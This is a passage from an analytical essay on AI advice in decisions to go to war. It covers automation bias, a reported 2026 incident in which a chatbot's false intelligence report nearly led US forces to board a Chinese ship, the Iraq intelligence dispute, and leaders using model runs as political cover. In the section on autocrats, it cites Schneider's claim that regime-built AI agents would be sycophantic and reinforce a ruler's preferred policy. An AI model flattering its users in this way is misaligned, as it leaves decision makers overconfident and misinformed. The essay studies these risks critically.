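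His trust might come instead from the system's success at easier jobs, such as identifying vehicles. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Advice about going to war is also much harder to check than advice in the aircraft experiments, where anyone could compare the easier pictures with a guide. The researchers left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias because some of them hid a feature completely, so people could not always tell whether the advice was right. Leaders face a similar problem with a forecast of how a war would end. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that military recommendations are already difficult to verify independently under time pressure. With more time, a war cabinet can test the assumptions behind a forecast,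 but it still cannot compare the forecast with the outcome before deciding.

Most of the participants decided alone, while leaders usually consult a group. A minister with different information may notice that a forecast is wrong, but several ministers who have all read the same AI briefing may take their agreement as confirmation that it is right. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments on teams, which would be more useful for this question than another survey of individuals.

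These comparisons make blind obedience to machine advice seem less likely in a war cabinet than in a missile battery, because leaders usually have more time and more advisers. But leaders are also freer to decide which advice to believe, and they get little feedback to show when they have chosen badly. None of the comparisons shows how often leaders would follow bad advice about a war.

### When leaders reject only unwelcome forecasts

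Algorithm aversion is more dangerous when leaders apply it selectively, accepting forecasts that support a war and finding reasons to reject the rest. If they distrusted every forecast equally, they would lose good warnings of defeat, but they would also ignore a machine's overconfident predictions of victory.

Suppose 100 leaders are each considering an attack, and 40 would win the war and 60 would lose. Without AI, half of each group would attack. An AI system forecasts every war and is right 80 percent of the time, so it predicts victory for 32 of the 40 leaders who would win and 12 of the 60 who would lose. If leaders accept the forecast, they attack only when it predicts victory, and if they reject it, they do what they would have done without it.

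| How the leaders treat the forecasts | Wars started | Wars lost |
|---|---|---|
| They reject all of them | 50 | 30 |
| They accept all of them | 44 | 12 |
| They accept only predictions of victory | 72 | 36 |
| They accept only predictions of defeat | 22 | 6 |

Leaders who accept only predictions of victory start 44 wars that the machine predicts they will win and another 28 that it predicts they will lose. They win half of their wars, compared with 40 percent for leaders who ignore the machine, so the forecasts improve their choices a little. But they also start 22 more wars and lose six more, so ignoring the forecasts entirely would do less harm than rejecting only predictions of defeat. The forecaster is equally accurate in every row.

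An experiment that measured only how often people follow a machine could miss a bias towards welcome advice. The leaders who believe only good news accept 44 of 100 forecasts, so they would look fairly sceptical. Researchers would have to compare how the same people respond to welcome and unwelcome advice.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people treat advice that confirms their views differently from advice that challenges them. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people saw bias mainly in the chatbots that challenged them. The Vincennes crew, expecting an attack, failed to act on the one reading that contradicted that expectation. A leader who favours war can also justify doubting an unwelcome forecast by pointing out that AI makes mistakes.

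A cautious president might instead dismiss his generals' AI-backed confidence and take only the AI's warnings seriously. In the example, this leads to the fewest wars, but it could also lead him to concede too much to an opponent he could have resisted. How selective rejection affects the risk of war therefore depends largely on what leaders wanted to do before they saw the forecast. To measure selective rejection, researchers would need to show officers forecasts for a plan they had worked on themselves, and randomly vary whether the machine predicted success or failure.

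## How a machine error travels through an organisation

Leaders can discount a machine-generated claim only if they know its source. An analyst, a reviewer and a briefer may each rewrite a claim before it reaches a cabinet, and the final version may read the same whether the claim came from a spy, a satellite or a chatbot. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false claim that came from a chatbot.

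### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

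Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account of how the report came about. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered this into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

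Four anonymous sources told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used AI and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

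CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. According to Menon's *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, CNN did not identify the AI system and could not tell whether it was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Nobody has explained publicly why officials took a second look. It is therefore unclear whether they did so as part of a routine check, which would suggest that the military's safeguards worked, or because a doubtful officer happened to say something, which would suggest that they nearly failed.

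The claim that the report almost started a war comes from one person. Boarding the ship would have been dangerous, but China might have responded with only a protest, and no public account shows either government considering war. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a false report brought the American military close to using force against a ship from a nuclear-armed state. The incident illustrates how an organisation can become too sure of something untrue, but it did not involve overrating the chances of victory.

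The circumstances may have made the claim easier to believe. One stated aim of the war was to ensure that Iran never acquired nuclear weapons, according to the Pentagon inspector general's report to Congress, *Operation Epic Fury* (DoD OIG, 2026). American forces were enforcing a blockade, and on May 20 Marines boarded an Iranian-flagged tanker they suspected of trying to break it. A report of nuclear parts on a ship in the region therefore matched what officers feared and called for an operation they already knew how to carry out.

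According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, responded by asking for inspectors general to investigate this incident and the strike on the school in Minab. They also wanted to know whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed. No inquiry into the ship incident appears to have been announced by early December.

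### What each step removes

An intelligence claim gets shorter as it moves up an organisation, because leaders have less time than analysts. The table follows a hypothetical example, a claim about a neighbouring country's army.

| Stage | What the text states | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | Six of the nine brigades near the border are probably short of fuel (60 to 85 percent likely), judging from satellite pictures taken in March and one intercepted call | How the model got from the pictures to the percentages |
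| Analyst's note | Imagery and intercepts suggest that most brigades near the border are short of fuel | The range, the date and the fact that there was only one call |
| Agency's report | The army on the border is short of fuel | The kind of evidence, and any sign of doubt |
| Leader's briefing | The enemy cannot sustain a long war | The fact that this is a guess based on fuel |
| Decision | The enemy will collapse within a month | Any reason to plan for a longer war |

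Nobody in this example lies, and each version fairly summarises the one before it except at the last two stages, where a claim about fuel becomes a forecast. The forecast is correct only if the shortage is real, no fuel arrives before the war and an army short of fuel would collapse. If these conditions are independent and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all three hold is about 51 percent.

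Suppose the leader's country has an 80 percent chance of winning if the enemy army collapses and a 40 percent chance if it does not. Its true chance of winning is then about 60 percent, but a leader who assumes the army will collapse will put it at 80 percent. That error would remove almost all of the margin for a settlement in the earlier bargaining example, even though the model's original output included the uncertainty.

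A chatbot can speed up this loss because staff can use one at every stage, to read the evidence, draft the report and shorten it for the briefing. It can also hide the loss. Writing an intelligence report in the proper format used to take training and time, so the format was modest evidence that a trained person had thought about the sources. The analyst in the ship incident got the format from a machine. Officers had good reason to trust reports that looked like that one, but its appearance no longer showed how much work had gone into it.

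*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) contrasts the incident with that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to alert his superiors when a computer detected an apparent American missile launch. Petrov knew that the warning came from a computer and could judge it accordingly. The officials planning to board the ship apparently learned only at the last moment that AI had helped to produce the report. Requiring a person to approve an operation is a weak safeguard if the report he relies on does not disclose AI's role, which is what he most needs to question.

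### One source that looks like several

Analysts normally trust a claim more when separate sources support it. This misleads them when several offices repeat the same source without saying so. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. They relied largely on one defector, codenamed Curveball, whose story was false. The claim appeared in many reports and in the American case for war at the United Nations, and most people who heard it could not have known how few sources it had.

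Repetition can create much false certainty. Suppose a minister thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then receives a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. He should put the chance that the claim is true at 75 percent. If two more offices repeat the report and he mistakes them for independent sources, he will multiply the odds by three twice more and arrive at 96 percent, although the repetitions gave him no new evidence.

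AI makes such repetition harder to notice. When one office copies another, the shared wording often reveals the copying, but a language model can reword the same claim each time. Three offices might also put the same document into the same model and get the same mistake in three reports. Using different companies' models would help less than it seems, because their errors tend to coincide, as Spiro found with forecasts.

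Errors could also spread through databases. The chatbot in the ship incident drew on government records. If the false report had entered those records, a second analyst could have asked another chatbot about the ship and received the first analyst's mistake as classified evidence. Nothing suggests that this happened. But as staff file more AI-written reports in the databases that their AI systems search, those systems could increasingly retrieve a model's old errors as support for new ones.

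Press coverage of the incident shows how easily this happens even without secrecy. Newspapers in several countries told the story within two days, but the accounts described here all go back to CNN. Menon and The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* both attributed the detail about the planes to two further sources, although CNN had attributed both the planes and the boarding party to one person. This raised the total number of sources from three to four. The Jerusalem Post also reported that an analyst had discovered the use of AI, whereas CNN reported that officials had discovered what the analyst did. These are small mistakes by people working quickly, and anyone can check them against CNN's public text. Officers usually cannot check a classified briefing against the original evidence in this way.

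### Groupthink and loss of skill

Groupthink can stop people from raising doubts in the meetings that are supposed to catch such mistakes, and AI could make this worse. If everyone has read the same machine-written summary beforehand, the discussion starts from its conclusion. A minister who disagrees with a human analyst can ask her how sure she is and which source she trusts least. If a model wrote the summary, the official presenting it may not know the answers, and the minister must then either drop the matter or hold up the meeting.

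A model could also have the opposite effect by putting an unpopular objection on the first page, which a junior official would not do. Which effect it has depends on what the staff ask for and what they pass on. A group that wants agreement will probably ask for a summary of what its members agree on.

Loss of skill is a slower problem. An analyst who reads hundreds of shipping manifests learns which descriptions are vague, which companies make mistakes and which goods have both civilian and military uses. Someone who has always given manifests to a chatbot may not notice an odd answer. Defense One quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions. It also reports research at Wharton, an American business school, on what the researchers called "cognitive surrender", in which people who used language models spent less and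 less time checking the results and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong.

That research did not study intelligence officers, and handing a task to software is often sensible. If software can gather data reliably, analysts have more time to question what the data mean, though many of them learned to judge data by doing the gathering themselves.

Reviewers' loss of skill may stay hidden for years. Today's senior reviewers learned the work before chatbots existed, so they can still recognise a bad answer that a junior analyst got from one. Their successors will have used chatbots from the start and may lack that skill. An organisation could therefore adopt AI, find that its reviewers catch most of the mistakes, and conclude that the arrangement is safe while the skill it depends on is disappearing. This would do most harm in rare events such as wars, because analysts have little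 chance to practise for them.

### Pressure for speed

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" to speed up the military's use of AI. According to a memo announcing the strategy, reported by The Jerusalem Post, three million civilian and military personnel would get access to leading models. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools, under different orders and safety standards. They also gave a serious reason for haste: the United States might one day have to fight China or another adversary that had adopted AI faster.

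Oversight has grown more slowly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI. According to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), that office had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. The vacancies do not explain the ship incident, because seven more people could not have read every intelligence report either. They are better evidence of the department's priorities. The senators similarly complained in their letter that the Pentagon's strategy treated governance as an obstacle to adoption.

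Faster writing also weakens review, even if the reviewers work as hard as before. Suppose analysts write 50 reports a day and reviewers have time to check them all. If AI lets the analysts write 200, the reviewers can check only a quarter of them properly, or give each one a quarter of the attention. More reports with serious errors can then get through, even if AI makes each report more accurate. If 4 percent of the original 50 reports contained a serious error and the reviewers caught three-quarters of these, one bad report would get through every two days. If AI halves the error rate but the reviewers can check only 50 of the 200 reports, about three bad reports will get through every day.

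Two days before CNN's story, witnesses at a congressional hearing also warned that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled targeting decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Commenting on the ship incident, the Chinese scholar Shen Yi similarly told the state-run Global Times that AI's advantages become risks when speed takes precedence over verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). His remark is not an official Chinese response, and state media have an interest in publicising American mistakes, but it matches what the American senators wrote.

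A government planning an invasion can usually wait a week for someone to trace a claim to its source. The officers planning the boarding probably had less time, because a ship can leave the area. Staff who get used to wartime deadlines may work the same way on decisions that allow more time.

### The school in Minab

According to Keating, the strike on the school in Minab on February 28, the first day of the war with Iran, probably began with a different kind of error, outdated data that someone had fed into the targeting system. Most of the people killed were children. Maven's exact role remains unclear.

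In the ship incident, the chatbot apparently drew a false conclusion from its material, whereas in Minab the system probably held a record that had once been accurate. An outdated record is hard to notice because nothing about it looks wrong, and its age tends to disappear when a database entry becomes a point on a map. Haste would have made checking harder. American forces struck about 1,000 targets that day, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many teams worked at once and planners may have prepared much of the list in advance.

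Palantir later changed Maven so that it would review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. This should help if the system holds newer information that conflicts with an old record, but it would help less if every record came from the same old entry, because they would all agree. The check might not have stopped the report on the Chinese ship either, because the chatbot misread raw intelligence that may have been sound.

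The mistake at Minab happened during a war, but old data could also distort a decision to start one. If a neighbour has moved or replaced its air defences since the last survey, a plan based on that survey will make a first strike look easier than it would be. A leader who saw only the expected losses could not tell that they were based on a two-year-old survey.

### What AI added to an old problem

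Intelligence agencies made mistakes like these long before they had chatbots. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none. The case closely resembles the events of 2026, down to the ship's nationality and the region. The Yinhe dispute did not lead to war, but Curveball's story, which also involved no AI, did far more harm.

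Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers". Such officers fail to explain how uncertain their data are, or never ask where the data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see its sources.

The ship incident supports her on both points. Without AI, an analyst could still have misread the manifest and written a false report. But he would have had to find the other evidence, fit it together and write the document himself, and during any of those tasks he might have noticed that the evidence did not support the conclusion. The chatbot did most of this work for him. Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias, which is plausible, although no public account describes what the analyst thought or whether he tried to check the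 answer.

Two years before the incident, Sarah Logan made a broader version of this argument in *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (2024), saying that language models were likely to worsen the existing failings of intelligence analysis. Her concern seems justified. Intelligence analysts work with incomplete evidence, some of which an adversary may have planted, so a good analyst pays attention to what is missing. A language model can write a fluent and seemingly complete answer from whatever material it has, and a reader may not notice that the most important document was never there. If the analyst's superiors already favour a conclusion, such an answer also gives them less reason to keep looking.

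Models have improved greatly since 2024, so they probably invent fewer facts than the ones available when Logan wrote. That reduces some of the danger, but a better model still lacks secret information that nobody has collected. Analysts may even check its output less because it is more accurate.

The ship incident shows that an AI error can pass through a real military organisation and come close to causing the use of force, which critics could previously describe only as a possibility. It does not show whether AI makes intelligence worse overall. That would require comparing the rates of serious errors in reports written with and without AI on similar subjects, and no agency has published such figures. The public also hears mainly about failures that someone chose to leak, and AI may have prevented other false alarms that remain secret.

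### The people who connect developers and users

Integrators are the people who fit an AI system into an existing institution. They tell developers what the users need, bring the system into line with other sources of intelligence, train people to interpret its output and plan for its failure. Few people notice them when they do this well. After a failure, people tend to blame either the company that built the software or the analyst who used it, and Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue in *Integrators at War* that this overlooks the integrators.

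The paper's examples come from older technology. Navies had ships and aircraft for years before they could combine them, partly because a plane needs a long runway to stop. Engineers solved this with ropes that catch a landing plane. Codes are an example of bad integration. In 1942, Japanese forces kept using the same codeword, AF, for one location. The Americans suspected it meant Midway, so they broadcast a false message that the island was short of water. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water, which confirmed the guess. A code with excellent mathematics can still fail because nobody has taught its users how to protect it.

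Müller and colleagues think that AI advice on going to war is harder to integrate than either of these. A navy can see whether a plane has landed, but a government may not know what it wants from an AI adviser beyond good advice. They also think that nobody can test whether the adviser failed, since nobody can know what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. They add that each decision to go to war typically involves a new enemy, so experience with the last one may not help.

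The claim about falsifiability goes too far if it covers everything an AI adviser produces. Nobody can rerun a war, but officials could have checked the cargo of the Chinese ship, as inspectors did check the Yinhe's. Decisions to use force usually depend on both factual claims and forecasts, and only the factual claims can be tested beforehand. An integrator could design the software to keep the two apart and attach a source and a date to every factual claim, so that these remain when staff shorten the text. This would make the facts behind a forecast of victory easier to check, though it would do little for the forecast itself.

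It is unclear whether anyone had done such work on the system in the ship incident. If the analyst used a commercial chatbot on his own initiative, there may have been no integrator. The answer drew on classified intercepts, which suggests a government system but does not prove it. If it was one, someone had connected a chatbot to secret databases, and apparently nothing ensured that readers of the finished report would know a chatbot had identified the cargo.

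## Machine authority as political cover

Officials can also use a machine's advice as political cover, citing it as an outside authority to justify a choice they have already made and to deflect blame for it. Suppose a defence minister already wants a war, but the cabinet doubts that it would be short. He can commission an AI assessment that predicts a quick victory and present it to his colleagues as neutral support for his view. If the war goes badly, he can claim that he followed the best analysis available. The assessment may not change the minister's own estimate, but it can remove the doubts of people who might have stopped him. An opponent of the war could use a forecast of disaster in the same way.

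This concern rests on human precedents and on experiments on other topics. None of this research documents a government using AI as cover for starting a war. Erskine and Miller wrote in January 2026 that the growing role they expect AI to play in decisions to go to war "remains speculative".

### Publishing only the helpful run

The minister's staff can shape the result without falsifying anything. They choose the question, and "Can our army reach the capital in a month?" is more likely to get an encouraging answer than "Will the war make us safer?" They also choose the assumptions, and in the earlier tank example a small change in one assumption changed which side won. They can then run the model several times and send the cabinet only the result they like.

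Suppose that a model predicts an easy victory under 30 percent of its plausible settings. If staff try five independent settings, the chance that none predicts an easy victory is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so they have an 83 percent chance of finding at least one that does. With ten settings, the chance rises to 97 percent. It would rise less if the settings shared most of their assumptions. But staff who know which assumptions matter can pick a setting that predicts an easy victory without searching at random.

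Ministers who don't know about the discarded runs will give the published one too much weight. Suppose they think the war is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it would be easy, 70 percent of plausible settings predict an easy victory, and if it would be hard, 30 percent do. If one randomly chosen run predicts an easy victory, ministers should raise the probability of an easy war from 50 to 70 percent. If the staff tried five settings and published the most favourable result, ministers should raise it only to about 55 percent, because the staff would probably have found a favourable run even if the war would be hard.

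Governments could always order a second study when they disliked the first, but a study by human analysts takes time and involves people who may object. Software makes it quick and easy to rerun a forecast with different settings in search of a victory. A faction that opposes the war can search the same settings for a defeat. Erskine and Miller expect rival agencies to build their own systems (the United States has 18 intelligence organisations), so a leader may receive conflicting machine assessments. This could help a cabinet by forcing it to ask why the forecasts differ, or it could let the leader pick the one he prefers.

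Political cover also depends on an audience that values the machine's supposed neutrality. That neutrality might add little authority with people like the Israeli military personnel who trusted human intelligence officers more than an AI system.

### The dispute over intelligence on Iraq

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments used the authority of their intelligence agencies to win support for war. In FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner calls this politicisation, the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences. Policymakers can do this directly, by bullying analysts, or indirectly, by hinting at which conclusions are welcome and what will happen to people who reach others.

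According to Rovner, analysts in both countries already suspected that Iraq had kept some chemical or biological weapons, but until mid-2002 they were candid about how little they knew. Policymakers then began asking the same questions repeatedly, and some analysts suspected that the policymakers wanted a particular answer. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, put Iraq's stock of chemical agents at 100 to 500 tons. No earlier estimate had exceeded 100 tons. The higher figure was based on the size of the stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War, not on new information. Three days after Congress received the estimate, the CIA published a version that omitted qualifying phrases such as "we judge" and played down disagreements between the agencies.

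In London, officials preparing a public dossier knew the intelligence had gaps and worried that readers would see assertions without evidence. Daniel Pruce, a member of the prime minister's communications staff, suggested, "Why don't we issue it in the name of the JIC?" The JIC, or Joint Intelligence Committee, prepares intelligence assessments for British ministers. Its name gave the dossier an authority that the prime minister's office lacked. A future government might hope to gain the same authority by citing an AI system.

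The Pentagon's policy office went further and wrote its own assessments of Iraq's links with al-Qaeda. The Pentagon's acting inspector general, Thomas Gimble, described them at a February 2007 hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report on the Activities* (2008). The office gave different officials three versions of one briefing. The White House version described an alleged meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and the lead September 11 hijacker as a "known contact", although the intelligence agencies doubted it had happened. It also included a slide claiming "fundamental problems" in how the agencies assessed the evidence. The director of central intelligence did not know about this briefing, so he could not answer it.

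Gimble concluded that the office's work was lawful and authorised but inappropriate, partly because some of it did not clearly show where it departed from the agencies' consensus. In DVIDS's *IG Report* (2007), the Pentagon emphasised the finding that the work was lawful and authorised. Eric Edelman, by then head of the policy office, replied that the work was appropriate and that the defense secretary and his deputy had ordered it, according to The Washington Times (2007). Their orders explain why the work was authorised but do not resolve Gimble's objection that readers could mistake a minority view for the agencies' own.

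Senator James Inhofe defended the policymakers more broadly at the hearing. He cited a Senate inquiry in which some analysts reported that persistent questions had led them to recheck their files and find information they had missed. Repeated questioning can therefore be good scrutiny or a search for a convenient answer. One test is whether policymakers question welcome conclusions as hard as unwelcome ones. The same test would work for a staff that keeps rerunning a model.

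### What the inquiries disagreed about

Official inquiries did not find that policymakers had forced analysts to change their views. The Arms Control Association reported that a presidential commission found no evidence of such pressure but described a working environment that "did not encourage skepticism". The commission had no authority to investigate how politicians used the intelligence. According to SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner thinks inquiries in both countries were fundamentally wrong about what happened before the war. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as pressure, since an analyst who learns which answers please his superiors can truthfully tell an inquiry that nobody ordered him to change anything.

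A later British inquiry found both sincere error and exaggeration. *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016) described an "ingrained belief" among officials and intelligence staff that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological capabilities. On March 17, 2003, days before the invasion, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee was still advising Prime Minister Tony Blair that Iraq had such weapons. But the government had also presented its judgments with unjustified certainty. American investigators found a similar mixture. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, many of the administration's general statements about Iraq's weapons matched the intelligence then available. But Jay Rockefeller, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the administration had repeatedly presented unsubstantiated or contradicted intelligence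 as fact.

Politics therefore probably explains the certainty of the public case better than it explains the underlying mistake. A leader might similarly believe an AI forecast of victory and still remove its margin of error before showing it to parliament. He would be overconfident himself and would also make others more confident than his evidence justified.

Rovner adds that publishing an estimate makes it harder to correct. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported no sign of a revived weapons programme, but neither country's agencies seriously reconsidered their estimates, because doing so would have meant admitting a public error. A government that had publicly cited a model's forecast would have the same reason not to rerun the model with new data.

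A minister can press an official for a different answer by threatening their career, which wouldn't work on a model. But an official can also leak their doubts to a newspaper or testify to a Senate committee. A minister who used a model instead would need the cooperation only of the few people who set it up, so fewer people could resist.

### Agency laundering

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) explain what is wrong with using a process to hide one's own part in a decision. In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it but wants to avoid her colleagues' anger, so she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote to abolish it. When people complain, she says the committee decided.

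They call this agency laundering, and their definition has five conditions. Applied to a president who wants a war, these would be:

1. The president is morally responsible for the decision.
2. He gives an AI system some part in bringing it about.
3. He presents the system as having qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This hides how far he caused the outcome himself.
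5. As a result, he fails to account properly for what happened.

The last condition is the most important. Rubel and colleagues hold that a responsible person must be open to demands for his reasons, and laundering prevents others from making those demands. Laundering can be wrong even if the decision was right. A president with good grounds for a war would still launder his agency if he gave parliament a model's score instead of those grounds.

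A second version of the example shows why laundering is hard to prove. The department head still wants to abolish the subject and knows how any committee would vote, but she appoints one because she believes the department should be run democratically. An outsider would see the same events in both versions, which differ in whether she set up the committee to avoid explaining herself. In the sincere version, she has to explain only why she appointed the committee. A president who uses a decision-support system could not so easily limit what he has to explain, because he still makes the choice to go to war.

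Erskine and Miller describe another way for leaders to escape responsibility. People who see AI as increasingly human may wrongly treat it as an agent that can bear responsibility for a decision, which would let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". They suggest that this mistake may sometimes be wishful thinking. Leaders can launder a decision through AI even if nobody makes this mistake, as long as the public believes that the machine was neutral and stops asking for the leaders' reasons.

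### Whether delegation shifts blame

People seem to blame someone less for a harmful decision if that person delegated it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this in *Shifting the Blame* with groups of four students in Zurich. The first player could divide 20 points, worth real money, equally or unfairly. The equal division gave everyone five points, while the unfair one gave the first and second players nine each and the other two one each. The first player could also let the second player choose. One of the other two players could then pay a point to take up to seven points from the others. In a separate version, the first player could delegate to a computerised die that chose the unfair division 40 percent of the time.

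| Who chose the unfair division | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player, who could have delegated to the second | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player, who could have used the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die, after the first player delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person reduced the first player's punishment by 69 percent, while delegating to a die reduced it by 36 percent. The first players seemed to expect this, since 56 percent of them delegated to the second player when punishment was possible, compared with 17 percent when it was not. In another, ten-round version, the disadvantaged players did not learn to punish delegation more harshly, and delegation became more common.

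A leader who uses an AI adviser still makes the decision himself, so this experiment probably overstates how much blame he could shift. It is also unclear whether people would treat an AI system more like the second player or the die. If they see it as a mere device, the leader may be able to shift less blame to it than to a human adviser.

Involving someone else can even increase punishment. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott ran an experiment in which a spokesperson could announce the decision maker's chosen division. When there was room to shift blame, people punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for unfair divisions that the spokesperson announced. A president who keeps the decision but uses a machine's output to justify it may be closer to this case than to real delegation.

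*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They tested how the autonomy of military AI affected support for using force, trust in the system and blame. The more autonomous the machine, the less people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. Greater autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought the system was, but it lowered their interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another.

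These experiments show that a machine can reduce the blame placed on a drone operator in a war already under way. That blame might instead fall on the president who approved the machine. None of the experiments measured how voters would judge a leader who started a war on an AI system's advice.

The authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee did not spare Blair from answering for Iraq. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016), he accepted full responsibility for the decision, "without exception or excuse", but this came 13 years after the invasion. Political cover may be enough to start a war even if it lasts only until parliament has voted.

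### Autocrats and obedient machines

Schneider argues that authoritarian leaders may be especially attracted to AI that supports what they already want. Such leaders tend to distrust their armed forces and keep control at the top, which makes those forces less capable. A ruler who doubts that his officers will obey may replace some of them with AI agents designed to support the regime. Schneider expects these agents to be even more sycophantic than other models, which would strengthen his confidence in his preferred policy.

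Her argument is plausible, but she offers no data on which governments choose compliant systems. A ruler who distrusts his generals may also distrust the engineers who build and update his software, since they could alter its advice or use it to spy on him. The officers it replaces may also have hidden bad news for fear of punishment. In that case, even a mediocre model could give him a more accurate picture, if he allows unfavourable reports into it and does not have it trained to please him.

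The Iraq case also shows that democratic leaders can want compliant advice. The American and British governments had to overcome public and parliamentary doubts, so they had a strong reason to invoke the authority of their intelligence agencies. An autocrat who can start a war without persuading anyone needs less political cover, though he may still need to convince his generals or his party. Advisers may therefore be more likely to mislead the ruler in an autocracy, while democratic leaders may be more likely to use advisers to mislead the public.

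Researchers could test Schneider's claim by comparing how similar systems perform under different governments after a leader has publicly committed to a policy, though the necessary records are likely to be secret. The claim would be supported if forecasts became more optimistic in autocracies but not in democracies, and weakened if autocrats kept using systems that predicted failure.

### Telling cover from sincere deference

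Timing can show whether advice could have caused a decision. If a president orders an invasion in May and commissions the model in June, the model's output cannot have caused his decision. Real decisions are rarely that clear. Chilcot described a letter of July 28, 2002, in which Blair assured President George W. Bush that he would be with him "whatever", but added that a coalition would require changes, including a shift in public opinion. The government published its dossier on September 24. This order suggests that the dossier served to win support for a policy Blair already favoured. But the British cabinet did not formally decide on war until the following March, and a leader who commits himself early may still believe the evidence he later publishes.

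Discarded runs are more revealing, although staff have good reasons to discard some, such as those that contain a typing error or use an old map. Investigators would want to know whether the staff applied the same standard to favourable runs, and whether they stopped looking for errors once they got the answer they wanted. Stopping after a fifth run because it was the first to predict victory would look more suspicious than completing five runs planned in advance.

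Selective citation is easier to detect, because investigators can compare what the model produced with what the leader told others. There were similar differences between the American estimate of October 2002 and its public version, and among the three versions of the Pentagon briefing. Some differences are innocent, since a government may have to remove secrets from a public document, but protecting secrets seldom requires it to present probable judgments as certain.

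The best evidence of whether leaders relied on a model or used it as political cover may be how they respond when its forecast changes. If new data lower the predicted chance of victory from 80 to 40 percent, leaders who relied on the model should hesitate or explain why the new result is wrong, while those who used it as cover will probably stop mentioning it. This would not settle every case, because people often believe advice more readily when it suits them, and leaders may not know their own motives.

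### What a record of every run could expose

AI could also make this kind of manipulation easier to catch. Gimble's office spent a year on its review, interviewed 72 people and reported almost four years after the invasion. If software kept a complete log, an investigator could find out within hours who had run a model, when, and with what assumptions.

The log could also change what ministers believe. In the earlier example, ministers who see only the one favourable run out of five, and know how the staff chose it, should raise their estimate of the chance of an easy war to about 55 percent. If they also see that the other four runs predicted a hard war, they should lower it to about 7 percent.

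An official who opposes the war could also change one assumption in the same model and ask the minister to defend the original figure, without building a rival model.

However, a record of dissent has limited value if few people see it. In the 2002 estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the judgment that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Before the invasion, the bureau's head, Carl Ford, raised with senior officials the possibility that it had not. The public version of the estimate played down such disagreements. A classified log might also go largely unseen until after a war had begun.

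Staff could also avoid the log by testing assumptions on another computer and entering only the successful ones in the official system, whose record would then be complete but misleading. And a log shows what someone asked but not why. Sarah Logan, whose work Erskine and Miller describe, worries that AI will replace documented deliberation, such as meeting minutes, with uncertainty about how a government reached its decision. She proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, which can assign responsibility without complete records. Those rules might help a court after an unjust war, but they would come too late to help a parliament decide whether to believe a forecast.

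## AI as a check on biased judgment

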